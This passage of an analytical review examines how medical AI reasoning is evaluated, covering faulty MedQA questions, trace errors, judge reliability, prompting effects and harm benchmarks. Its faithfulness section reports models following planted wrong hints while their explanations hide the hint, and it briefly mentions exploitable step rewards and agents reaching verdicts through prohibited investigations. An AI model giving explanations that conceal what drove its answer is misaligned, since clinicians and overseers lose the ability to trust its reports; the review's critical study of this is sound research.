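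This pattern fits with errors spreading, but hard questions could also produce it by causing separate errors early and late. The scoring also creates part of the link, because a sentence counted as valid if it matched a reference explanation or helped to reach the correct answer. Sentences in a trace heading for a wrong answer therefore had fewer ways to count as valid. Vague sentences could also count as invalid, so these are not rates of false statements.

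### Faulty questions and faulty reasoning

Some apparent reasoning errors are errors in the test. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) ran OpenAI's o1 on the 1,273 MedQA test questions in January 2025 for *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*. The model got 63 wrong, an accuracy of 95%. The researchers then looked up those 63 questions in the online question banks they came from.

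Twenty-six of these questions (41%) were faulty. Fourteen lacked an image that the answer depended on, such as a chest scan for a woman with heartburn. The other 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks have since corrected them. One was about the likely cause of a baby's heart murmur. The corrected version adds that the baby's muscles go into spasm when someone takes her blood pressure, which points to a missing piece of chromosome 22 rather than to the mother's drinking.

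Neither o1 nor o3-mini pointed out a problem with any of the 26 questions. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers tested later, flagged six.

The faulty questions account for about 2 points of o1's score, enough to change the order of leading models with similar scores. But removing them would inflate o1's score, because the researchers checked only the questions it got wrong. MedQA presumably contains other faulty questions that o1 got right through luck or memory.

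Two of the researchers read o1's traces for the remaining 37 questions and sorted the errors into four classes:

| Class | Errors by o1 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | 11 | Stressed a man's asbestos exposure and neglected his heavy smoking, weight loss and anaemia, which pointed to lung cancer |
| Treatment decisions | 11 | Chose griseofulvin for a fungal skin infection, although guidelines recommend itraconazole |
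| Diagnostic reasoning | 9 | Recommended a blood thinner after a brief stroke-like attack, before a scan of the brain's blood vessels |
| Basic principles of ethics and statistics | 6 | Missed that a p-value assumes there is no real effect |

On the same 37 questions, GPT-4.5 made 22 errors, o3-mini 19 and DeepSeek-R1 23. The mix of error types differed between models, with information synthesis accounting for 11 of o1's errors but only three to five of each other model's. The totals can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose questions that o1 had failed.

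The classes describe poor medical judgement, and none is specifically for invented findings. The study examined only wrong answers, so it also missed every false step that led to a right answer, as Liu, Liu and Wright acknowledge.

### Changing the model's internal activity

The same study tried to improve a model's reasoning through its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Each number usually plays a part in representing many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts such a list into a longer one whose entries, called features, are mostly zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

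The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion adjustable values. They looked for features that became active around words typical of reasoning, then boosted those features while the model answered questions. This is called steering. Accuracy rose slightly:

| Test | No steering | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
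| PubMedQA | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% |
| MedMCQA | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% |

The gains on MedQA and PubMedQA are unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on MedMCQA could be. Steering did not make the traces more truthful. The average number of false claims per MedQA trace was 2.61 without steering and 2.56 at strength 2, and on MedMCQA it rose from 2.20 to 2.38. The traces also became longer, with the average PubMedQA trace growing from 670 tokens to 2,187 at strength 4.

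The researchers did not test boosting unrelated features, so the gain may not depend on the original features' link to reasoning. Results from a model that scores 57% on MedQA may also not apply to one that scores 95%.

### Counting false steps

Liu, Liu and Wright used GPT-5-mini as a judge to count false claims in the traces. It labelled each one as a factual hallucination, which contradicts medical knowledge, or an input hallucination, which contradicts the prompt. The claim that neostigmine treats organophosphate poisoning is a factual hallucination, and the claim that the man with chest pain had a CT scan, which nobody had done, is an input hallucination.

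Which kind of false claim is more common depends on the task. Without steering, 2.49 of the 2.61 false claims in an average MedQA trace were factual. On PubMedQA, 0.38 of 1.06 were, presumably because those questions supply an abstract that the model can misreport.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) uses a more detailed procedure, in which a judge model compares each claim with the patient's notes and labels it as supported, contradicted or not in the notes. If the supplied reference material does not settle a medical fact, the judge searches 346,691 passages from textbooks and a medical reference work. It also checks whether the trace contradicts itself. A claim that is not in the notes may still be true. For instance, step 3 of the farm worker's trace comes from general medical knowledge.

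A judge can miss false steps or reject correct ones, so a tester needs to measure both errors. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had the best overall score of the general models and caught 79% of the false steps. QwQ-32B caught 86%, but it also rejected 84% of the correct steps in the same traces. A small model the researchers trained for this task caught 76% and raised a false alarm in only 2% of sound traces. But it missed nearly half of the skipped prerequisites, perhaps because when a step is missing, there is no false sentence to detect.

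A physician reviewed 100 of GPT-5-mini's labels and agreed with 96, but nobody could estimate how many false claims the model had missed.

People do not always agree on which steps are wrong. Physicians who independently marked the same steps for Zheng and colleagues agreed on 84.7% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

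Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The physicians' kappa was 0.69, which implies that they would have agreed on about 51% of steps by chance.

For *Med-HEAL* (2026), three medical students reviewed models' answers about hospital discharge summaries, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.287). GPT-4o later matched the study's final human labels on 94 of 100 sampled items, but those labels are an unreliable standard if the students agreed so little. In *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which covers medical calculations, a model judge agreed with experts on 78% to 98% of steps, depending on the type of step.

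A judge's instructions can change the measured hallucination rate more than the model being tested does. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) measured hallucinations in medical notes that a model wrote from 100 doctor-patient conversations. A strict judge put the rate at 35.2%. It counted "postprandial pain" as a hallucination because the patient had said "pain after I eat". When the instructions allowed synonyms and reasonable inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The judge and the annotators may still have flagged different statements.

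### Unstable answers and false claims

If false steps come from unstable reasoning, repeated runs might reveal where to expect them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MedMMV* with a pilot that ran 100 medical questions, some with images, 15 times each. Three models rated every reply. When a run departed from the most common answer so far, its chance of a high hallucination score was 13.3% higher. Questions whose leading answer changed more often also had worse average scores.

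The researchers conclude that early uncertainty makes the reasoning switch paths, which raises the risk of hallucination. Their pilot cannot show this because the 15 runs were independent, so early runs could not affect later ones, and a "switch" was just a run with a minority answer. They also estimate that about 225% of the effect passes through switching, which makes no sense as a share.

The hallucination score is also a poor measure of false claims, because it falls as the ratings for truthfulness, informativeness and consistency with the image rise. A text answer with full marks for truthfulness but three out of five for informativeness would have a "hallucination rate" of 40%. The pilot supports the more modest finding that models tend to write worse replies to questions they answer differently from run to run.

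### Whether the trace shows what produced the answer

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes faithfulness as the clearest gap in current evaluation methods. It argues that faithfulness needs its own measure because even correct and complete reasoning may not be what led to the answer.

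The clearest medical evidence comes from planted hints. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it just as readily.

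The researchers knew that a hint they had added had changed these answers. Most of the explanations did not mention the hint, so a reader would have had no sign of the real cause. The test covered only the explanations that the models returned with their answers. Some models also produce hidden reasoning first, and the hint may have appeared there.

A second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is harder to interpret. The models listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that many of the stated steps were not the real reasons for it. But most cases contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Without the drooling, the farm worker's small pupils and slow heart would still suggest poisoning,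 and a doctor would probably give the same answer.

The removals slightly lowered accuracy in all three models, so they spoiled more answers than they corrected. The researchers also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, but they are comparing the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with.

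Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Removing a concept the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time, including 21% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models can reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

Random variation may explain much of this. One of the models, OpenBioLLM, gave its most common answer in only 73% of repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7. At that setting, asking the same question again would change at least 27% of its answers on average, compared with 28% when a concept was removed. Wrong answers also tend to be less stable than right ones, which could produce the gap between them. MedGemma 27B repeated its answer in 96% of runs, so more of its 23% change rate probably comes from the missing concepts.

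### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Training that rewards only the final answer cannot separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each question several times, and the training program scores each attempt against the others:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model attempts the farm worker's case four times and answers atropine twice and neostigmine twice. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Each score applies to every token in its attempt, so if an atropine attempt includes the invented blood test, training makes that invention more likely. Training also makes correct steps less likely when they appear in a wrong attempt, such as a neostigmine attempt that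 identifies the poison and the antidote correctly before its last step.

The alternative is to reward each step. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answer rewards are easy to collect when software can check the answer. Step rewards give more detailed feedback, but they are harder to collect, and a model can more easily exploit them if they are badly designed. *FaithMed* (2026) uses step rewards to train models that search for medical evidence. A judge scores how well each step finds, appraises or applies that evidence, and the training program compares the step with others taken from a similar position.

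Jung and colleagues penalize early errors more heavily during training. When the final answer is wrong, an invalid first step receives about 2.7 times the penalty of an invalid last step. Before training, 58.6% of first failures came in the first 40% of the reasoning trace. Standard GRPO reduced this share to 21.6%, and their method reduced it to 13.4%.

Accuracy improved much less, with the new method beating GRPO by only 0.4 to 1.1 points on average across eight tests, depending on the model. GPT-5-mini judged the steps in both training and the final evaluation, so the models may partly have learned to write sentences that this judge accepts. The rise in late first failures, from 12.3% to 46.5%, also describes only where the first failure occurs, not how many traces contain one.

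The extra penalties apply only when the final answer is wrong. If a reasoning trace includes an invented blood test but ends with the correct answer, atropine, the false step slightly lowers the reward for the whole attempt, but training may still reinforce that step.

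## Whether step-by-step reasoning reduces medical errors

A model that reasons step by step can make a mistake at each step, but it can also work out something it would have missed by answering at once. Two large studies from 2025 measured the net effect of asking models to reason this way. In one, it reduced errors in 86.4% of comparisons, but in the other, it lowered the scores of 86.3% of the models.

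### Two studies with opposite results

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on Med-HALT, a set of seven tasks designed to draw out invented answers. Three of the tasks test reasoning: judging whether a suggested answer is right, noticing that no option is right, and recognising a nonsensical question. The other four test recall, for example by giving the model a paper's title and asking for its address in the PubMed database. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%, so its error rate fell by about three-quarters.

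Med-HALT essentially counts a wrong answer as a hallucination. It gives one point for a right answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one, without checking the statements that led to the answer. Step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant improvement in 86.4% of comparisons, but that figure does not measure how large the typical improvement was.

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from health records, published case reports and online consultations. The tasks included making a diagnosis, extracting every drug or event from a note, assigning billing codes, answering a question and writing a summary. One prompt asked for the answer alone, and the other asked for a detailed step-by-step analysis followed by the answer.

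Classification tasks were scored on accuracy. In extraction tasks, a model got credit only if it found an item and all its details, such as a drug's dose. For questions and summaries, the score measured how many words the reply shared with a reference answer. The step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-4o's average score from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, DeepSeek-R1's from 44.2 to 42.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 44.8 to 43.3. Across all the models, the average loss, calculated from the published scores, was about 2.3 points. Four other pairs of prompts, tested on four models, gave similar losses, so the result does not depend on one particular wording.

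### Answering exam questions and reading records

Both studies scored final answers, so the conflict must come from something else. The most obvious difference is the type of task. Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tested 77 models on hard exam-style questions and ran a selection of them with several prompts. Their results cover 15 model configurations, with two of the models appearing both with and without built-in reasoning. Comparing the plain prompt with the step-by-step one gives:

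| Questions | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Median change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (some have no right option or lack information) | 13 | 1 | +3.3 |
| MedQA (hardest questions) | 11 | 4 | +2.7 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 7 | 8 | −0.6 |
| mARC-QA (misleading cues) | 5 | 9 | −1.4 |

Step-by-step prompts helped most consistently on MetaMedQA, which, like Med-HALT, tests whether models can detect faulty questions or answer options. They did not help on PubMedQA, where the answer depends on reading a supplied text, as in most of Wu and colleagues' tasks. Each set has about 100 questions, so a change of a few points in one model is weak evidence, but the pattern across models fits the explanation that the benefit depends on the type of task.

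Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores on mARC-QA, so it does not always help with exam-style questions. When a question contains a misleading cue, writing out the usual association may make a model less likely to abandon it, but the scores alone do not establish that this is the cause.

*Med-HEAL* also tested five small models on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. Prompting the models to extract the evidence before answering lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 points in four of them and raised it by 1.3 points in Qwen3-8B. A prompt to answer first and explain afterwards did slightly better on average, although an explanation written after an answer cannot improve that answer.

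Reading a record often requires copying rather than inference. If a note lists nine drugs with their doses, a model can simply copy the list. Reasoning through each drug first gives it more chances to drop one or change a dose. A clinician who reviewed reasoning traces for Wu and colleagues also found that models treated patients' past conditions as current. But the researchers averaged their results over all eight types of task, so it is unclear whether diagnosis suffered as much as extraction.

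### Model strength and the length of the trace

Wu and colleagues also conclude that weaker models lose more from step-by-step prompts. They divided the models into five groups by their score with the plain prompt and expressed each loss as a percentage of that score. The same losses look different in points:

| Group of models | Loss as a share of the score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest fifth | 5.8% | 2.4 |
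| Second | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| Third | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Weakest fifth | 9.9% | 1.9 |

The weakest models lost the fewest points. Their percentage losses were larger mainly because they started from low scores, so this study gives little reason to expect that stronger models will avoid losing points.

The finding on length has a similar problem. The researchers sorted the answers of four models by trace length and found that GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% of its score for the shortest traces to 15% for the longest. They compared both prompts on the same questions, which rules out the simplest objection, that long traces go with hard questions. But scores were lower on the questions with long traces, and the same loss in points is a larger percentage of a lower score. A loss of 3 points is 6% of a score of 50 but 10% of a score of 30. Trace length also depended on the model's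 own output, so testing whether length itself does harm would require varying it while keeping the question the same.

False statements in the traces do not clearly explain the loss either. Using OpenAI's o3 as a judge on three tasks, Wu and colleagues found hallucinations in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and 25.4% of Llama 3.3-70B's. Yet over all 87 tasks, GPT-4o lost slightly more of its score than Llama (8.0% against 7.6%). The clinician who checked o3's judgments found that nearly all the hallucinations it flagged were real, but the check did not measure how many false statements it missed.

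### How the program reads the answer

Some of the loss may come from how the answers are scored, because a model that writes a long analysis has more ways to end with an answer the scoring program cannot read. If a model's score is 44 and one reply in 20 becomes unreadable, the score falls by about 2.2 points, nearly the average loss in Wu and colleagues' study. One of their later analyses included only models that gave valid replies more than 90% of the time, so unreadable replies were common enough to matter.

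MedGemma 27B's low scores in the study by Merenda and colleagues seem to reflect, at least in part, how its answers were scored. The step-by-step prompt cut its score on the hard MedQA questions from 32.7% to 11.7%, while a prompt with three worked examples raised it to 39.7%. On MedBullets, the model scored 22.8% with the plain prompt but 1.1% when asked for a discussion between several medical roles. Guessing among the five options would give about 20%, so a loss of medical knowledge seems unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers had removed the option letters and asked for the full text of the chosen option, so a reply that paraphrased the option or never stated it clearly could have been marked wrong. The step-by-step loss that Sadanandan and Behzadan reported for the smaller MedGemma 4B has a similar weakness.

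Many models in this study scored below random guessing even with plain prompts. The choice of questions contributed to this, and the marking may have too. Most of the questions came from a collection limited to those that fewer than half of the tested systems had answered correctly, which favours questions with a tempting wrong option. The scores are therefore poor estimates of medical ability.

*Med-HEAL* avoids much of the marking problem because GPT-4o judged whether each free-text answer matched the reference. Scores in that study changed little and in both directions, which suggests that unreadable answers explain part of the loss in the larger study. They probably do not explain all of it, because Llama 3.1-8B still scored 2.6 points lower when it extracted the evidence first.

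### Built-in reasoning

Developers have trained many newer models to write a reasoning trace without being asked, and some of these models let the user switch this on or off. Wu and colleagues ran eight sizes of Qwen3 both ways. When the prompt asked only for the answer, all eight scored higher with built-in reasoning switched on, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Qwen3-8B rose from 33.9 to 40.0.

This result, from the paper's own table, changes the meaning of its title. Reasoning before answering improved performance on clinical records when the models had learned to do it in training, but asking for an additional written analysis lowered the scores of most of the same models. On these tasks, a hospital would do better to leave built-in reasoning on and ask only for the answer.

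Merenda and colleagues found a similar benefit on exam questions. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 21.0% to 30.3% on the hard MedQA questions and from 12.0% to 25.0% on MetaMedQA. But it lowered the mARC-QA score from 52.7% to 45.0%, so misleading cues remain a problem for trained reasoning too.

Step-by-step reasoning can lead a model to give more correct answers and also make more false statements. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) used an automatic detector on the replies of 15 models and found a hallucination rate of 68.7% for reasoning models and 64.7% for the others. The researchers attribute the difference to false premises that spread through the reasoning trace. However, the two groups contain different models, so the four-point gap may come from other differences between them. The Qwen3 comparison is stronger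 evidence about how reasoning affects accuracy, because it changes only the reasoning setting.

### The errors that remain

In a study by Kim and colleagues, physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than missing medical knowledge. In one test case that illustrates this kind of error, a patient developed a dry cough before starting enalapril, a blood pressure drug that often causes one. According to *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures*, models still attributed the cough to the drug, and some recommended stopping it. HLTH (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that the cough came first and then ignored this in its conclusion. A patient who stopped the drug would still have the cough and could lose control of their blood pressure.

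The 64% to 72% should not be taken as a general rate. In the first version of the paper, Kim and colleagues report that seven medically qualified annotators reviewed answers about 20 published hospital cases. One of the three tasks was to put events in order, so the test was bound to produce errors about time. The annotators also disagreed about the type of hallucination, with agreement of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the same GPT-4o timeline, one annotator objected that it omitted the patient's stomach surgery, another that it overlooked the dates of two visits, and a third that it placed findings at the wrong time.

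The same review found large differences between models. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 24.6% for ordering events and 18.7% for interpreting laboratory results, while the rates for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.5% or lower on both tasks. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 cases, but they suggest that errors about time are avoidable in language models.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed people who use these tools. Their revised abstract describes 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients. According to the first version of the paper, 75 people responded between September and December 2024, and 70 completed the survey. Only 23 of the 75 were physicians, while 29 were medical researchers, 15 were data scientists or analysts, and most of the rest were biomedical engineers. That version also reports that 37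 respondents had encountered hallucinations, which is hard to reconcile with 91.8%.

The 84.7% figure for harm may include everyone who reported any impact from hallucinations. Of the 59 respondents who rated that impact from 1 (no impact) to 5, 50 (84.7%) chose 2 or higher, but 22 of them rated it as low and only seven as high or very high. If the figure was calculated this way, it overstates the concern. The more useful finding is that 51 respondents, or 85% of those who answered, checked suspect output against other sources. The survey shows that people who work with these models encounter such errors, but it doesn't measure how often the errors occur or harm anyone.

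### Whether medical training helps

In Kim and colleagues' test, the median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for medical ones. They conclude that broad reasoning ability matters more than medical training. But they compared leading commercial models with much smaller medical ones. The medical models in the first version included MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, each with 13 billion parameters and built on an early Llama model.

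It is fairer to compare a medical model with the general model it was built from. In Wu and colleagues' results for the plain prompt, MedGemma 27B scored 40.8 and Gemma 3 27B scored 39.9. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model based on Qwen2.5-72B, scored 41.0, against 41.6 for the original. The HuatuoGPT-o1 version based on Llama 3.1-70B scored 33.9, against 39.1 for the original. These differences are all much smaller than 25 points. Medical training seems to have helped on the hard MedQA questions that Merenda and colleagues used, where MedGemma 27B scored 32.7% and Gemma 3 27B scored 19.0%.

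Model size and age therefore probably explain most of the gap that Kim and colleagues found. Medical training has a smaller effect, and can improve or worsen performance depending on the model and the task.

### Systems that work through a case in stages

The best results for multi-step diagnosis come from systems that gather information as they go. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other's conclusions. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more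 typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

This is strong evidence that models can handle a long diagnostic process, in which an early mistake can lead to the wrong tests. The result on emergency cases matters more for everyday care, because a generalist would normally refer a patient with one of the very hard conditions to a specialist. But the comparison with physicians does not show how much the staged procedure adds to the underlying model. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier study of MAI-DxO published as a preprint by Nori and colleagues in 2025, also tested the underlying model alone. OpenAI's o3 was 78.6% accurate alone and 79.9% accurate within MAI-DxO, which spent about 70% less on tests. A more expensive configuration reached 85.5%. Most of the accuracy thus came from o3, and the procedure mainly reduced spending on tests.

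A score for the final diagnosis also leaves out how the system reached it. Two systems can get the same score for diagnosing an aortic dissection, even if one did so after a scan of the aorta and the other after giving blood thinners for a supposed heart attack and seeing the patient deteriorate. The score also stays the same if the system invents a finding, orders a needless biopsy or guesses correctly. It does not show whether the system would have stopped if the evidence had been insufficient.

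*Clinicare Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue) tested 16 systems that search patient records and take several steps before reaching a verdict. Across 750 real patient cases, every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed. In the worst result, one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited. A system with that rate and 80% accuracy would reach the right answer by a permitted route in only 64% of cases. MAI-DxO was not among the systems tested, so the rate does not carry over to it, but the same check would be worth running.

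### Comparing the remedies

Retrieval gives the model a source for its medical facts. In the first version of their study, Kim and colleagues tried both a medical knowledge base and an internet search. Gemini 2.0's thinking version had its lowest hallucination score with internet search, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini improved less. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an evaluation of older models, found that retrieval helped them support their statements with references but was "no panacea". Retrieval is best suited to filling gaps in knowledge. It would not have helped with the cough, because the models already had the information that enalapril can cause one, and the prompt contained the dates. Retrieved text can also mislead models, as it did when Manczak and colleagues gave them accurate passages about the wrong disease.

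*Med-HEAL* tested a different use of search, in which software finds a similar past case and shows the model a good answer, a corrected mistake, or both. Changes in accuracy ranged from a 5.4-point loss to a 0.7-point gain. The largest loss was for BioMistral-7B, which can take in only about 4,000 tokens, so the example left less room for the patient's own notes.

Self-critique did better. The model answers the question, looks for the most serious error in its answer and, if it finds one, writes a new answer with the help of a similar case. It then decides which version to keep. These are the accuracies before any correction for errors by the judge:

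| Model | Plain prompt | Extract evidence first | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 52.9% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 89.1% | 86.5% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 87.7% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 93.7% | 93.4% |

The paper's headline figures, which adjust for the judge's errors, do not match those in the table. They show a gain of 2.3 points for BioMistral, where the table shows a loss of 3.0. The adjustment cannot turn a loss into a gain, because a higher raw score always gives a higher adjusted score. The improvement for DeepSeek-R1-8B appears in both sets of figures and is the most reliable, but the sizes of the other improvements are uncertain. The procedure took two to four times as long as a plain answer.

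Whether self-critique helps depends on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. If it corrects 30% of wrong answers and changes 5% of right ones to wrong, a model with 77 right answers out of 100 gains about 7 and loses about 4. A model with 90 right answers gains 3 and loses 4.5, so it ends up worse. This may be why the less accurate DeepSeek model gained most, although BioMistral, the least accurate model, could not follow the instructions to find its own mistakes. A strong model can become much less accurate, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when Manczak and colleagues asked it to check for unsupported assumptions.

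Checking each step against an outside source addresses reasoning hallucinations most directly, but there is less evidence for it. Kim and colleagues describe Chain-of-Knowledge, a method that has the model draft its reasoning, then searches for relevant knowledge and corrects the draft before the model answers. Across questions from medicine, physics and biology, it improved accuracy by an average of 4.9% over ordinary step-by-step prompts. That average does not show how much the method helped on medical questions alone, or whether checking steps against clinical guidelines would work as well.

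Zheng and colleagues trained a small step-checking model that caught 76% of false steps and raised a false alarm in 2% of sound traces. At those rates, if 20 of 100 traces each contained one false step, the model would flag about 15 of them, along with one or two of the 80 sound traces, and miss about five. A doctor could review 17 flagged traces far more easily than all 100. A guideline can confirm that atropine treats organophosphate poisoning, but steps about the patient, such as whether the pupils are small, need checking against the record, and steps about the order of events need checking against the dates.

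## What happens when doctors and patients rely on the answers

A wrong answer harms a patient only if the user fails to notice the error and then acts on it. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers contain a serious error. If doctors catch 60 of these errors, act on half of the other 40 answers, and a quarter of those actions cause injury, five patients are hurt. If they catch only 20 and the other rates stay the same, ten patients are hurt.

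Each of the three failures makes an error harder to notice. A doctor who sees "95%" beside both right and wrong answers can't use the number to decide which ones to check. Users usually don't notice prompt sensitivity, because most ask a question once and never see the answer that another wording would have produced. A reasoning hallucination, such as the invented CT scan, can seem to confirm a wrong answer. Most of the people Kim and colleagues surveyed checked output they found suspect, but these failures give users less reason to be suspicious.

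### Advice that could cause severe harm

NOHARM, a benchmark from 2026, measures how often a system's advice could hurt a patient. Its 100 cases cover ten specialties and come from written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Physicians changed enough details to protect the patients' identities. To produce 1,000 variants, specialists chose ten small changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history.

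Eight models proposed sensible and unsuitable actions for each case. After physicians merged the duplicates, 4,249 actions remained, or about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, and the ratings define two kinds of error:

| Rating | What counts as an error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | Recommending the action (commission) | Severe, moderate or mild |
| 4 to 6 | Nothing | None counted |
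| 7, 8 or 9 | Leaving the action out (omission) | Mild, moderate or severe |

Potential harm counts as severe only if all three physicians agree that it is.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction. Recommending an unsafe infusion is an error of commission, while cancelling it but leaving out the referral would be an error of omission.

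In a test of 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Omissions are especially hard to notice because every sentence in the answer can be true. For the man with chest pain, a model might correctly diagnose a torn aorta and recommend a scan, but never mention that he should not have blood thinners. Its high confidence in the diagnosis would be justified, but the doctor could not use that confidence to detect the missing warning.

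Scores were lower on the clinically equivalent variants. The researchers plotted each system's worst score on a case against the number of versions it had answered. A worst score can only fall or stay the same as versions are added, and random sampling contributes to the fall, so the drop does not measure prompt sensitivity alone. The comparison between systems is more informative, and the clinical tools' worst scores fell less than those of the general models.

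The clinical tools also gave better advice overall, though retrieval may not be the only reason. General models improved when the prompt asked for a complete answer, while several clinical tools did better without that request, probably because their developers had already built in similar instructions. But Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) found that general models outperformed specialised tools on other medical benchmarks, so a hospital can't assume that a clinical product is safer than a general model.

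### What the harm figures mean for patients

Recommending nothing had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model tested. The best system avoided over 90% of that potential harm. This matters where patients wait months for a specialist or never see one. But a doctor without AI would rarely do nothing, so the 37% is not an estimate of the potential for severe harm in ordinary care.

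The percentages for the AI systems show how often a patient could be severely harmed if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan and followed it exactly, not how often patients were injured. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without a reminder. The grading program was strict, and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. This strictness was not simply random error, because the program agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.78).

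A rate per case also rises with the number of essential actions, just as a longer reasoning trace is more likely to contain an error. The cases were puzzling but mostly not urgent, so the rates may not apply to emergency departments or simple visits.

### Asking other models to check

NOHARM also tested having models review advice before anyone used it. A model could revise its own answer, pass it to another model, or combine answers from several models. Review worked best when a strong model produced the final answer. Scores averaged 2.6 percentage points higher when a model reviewed another model's answer than when it reviewed its own, probably because models from different companies make somewhat different mistakes.

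Adding more reviewers did not always help, and a weak final reviewer could make the advice worse. Like self-critique, review can introduce errors into good answers as well as fix wrong ones.

Models can also differ in what they score as harmful. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five open models scored 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for misinformation were 0.40 times the panel's average, while Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the average. The framework uses the median score, which limits the influence of one unusual model but cannot correct a mistake that most of the models share.

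### Physicians who leave out good advice

A doctor can also review a model's advice, and NOHARM's randomised study tested how well this works. In April 2026, 101 US physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine each wrote plans for six cases. They used conventional resources for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. Having each physician work under all three conditions reduces the effect of differences in skill.

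Access to AI improved physicians' plans, but those who used it still scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. Part of the reason, based on the chat records, is that the 72 physicians who used the supplied chat often left GPT-5.4's good suggestions out of their plans. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a better score.

If the physicians had added every GPT-5.4 recommendation to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians and the model had therefore missed different things. This does not mean that doctors should accept every suggestion, because the ratings covered medical harm to the patient but not cost. A plan full of expensive, marginally useful tests could still score well.

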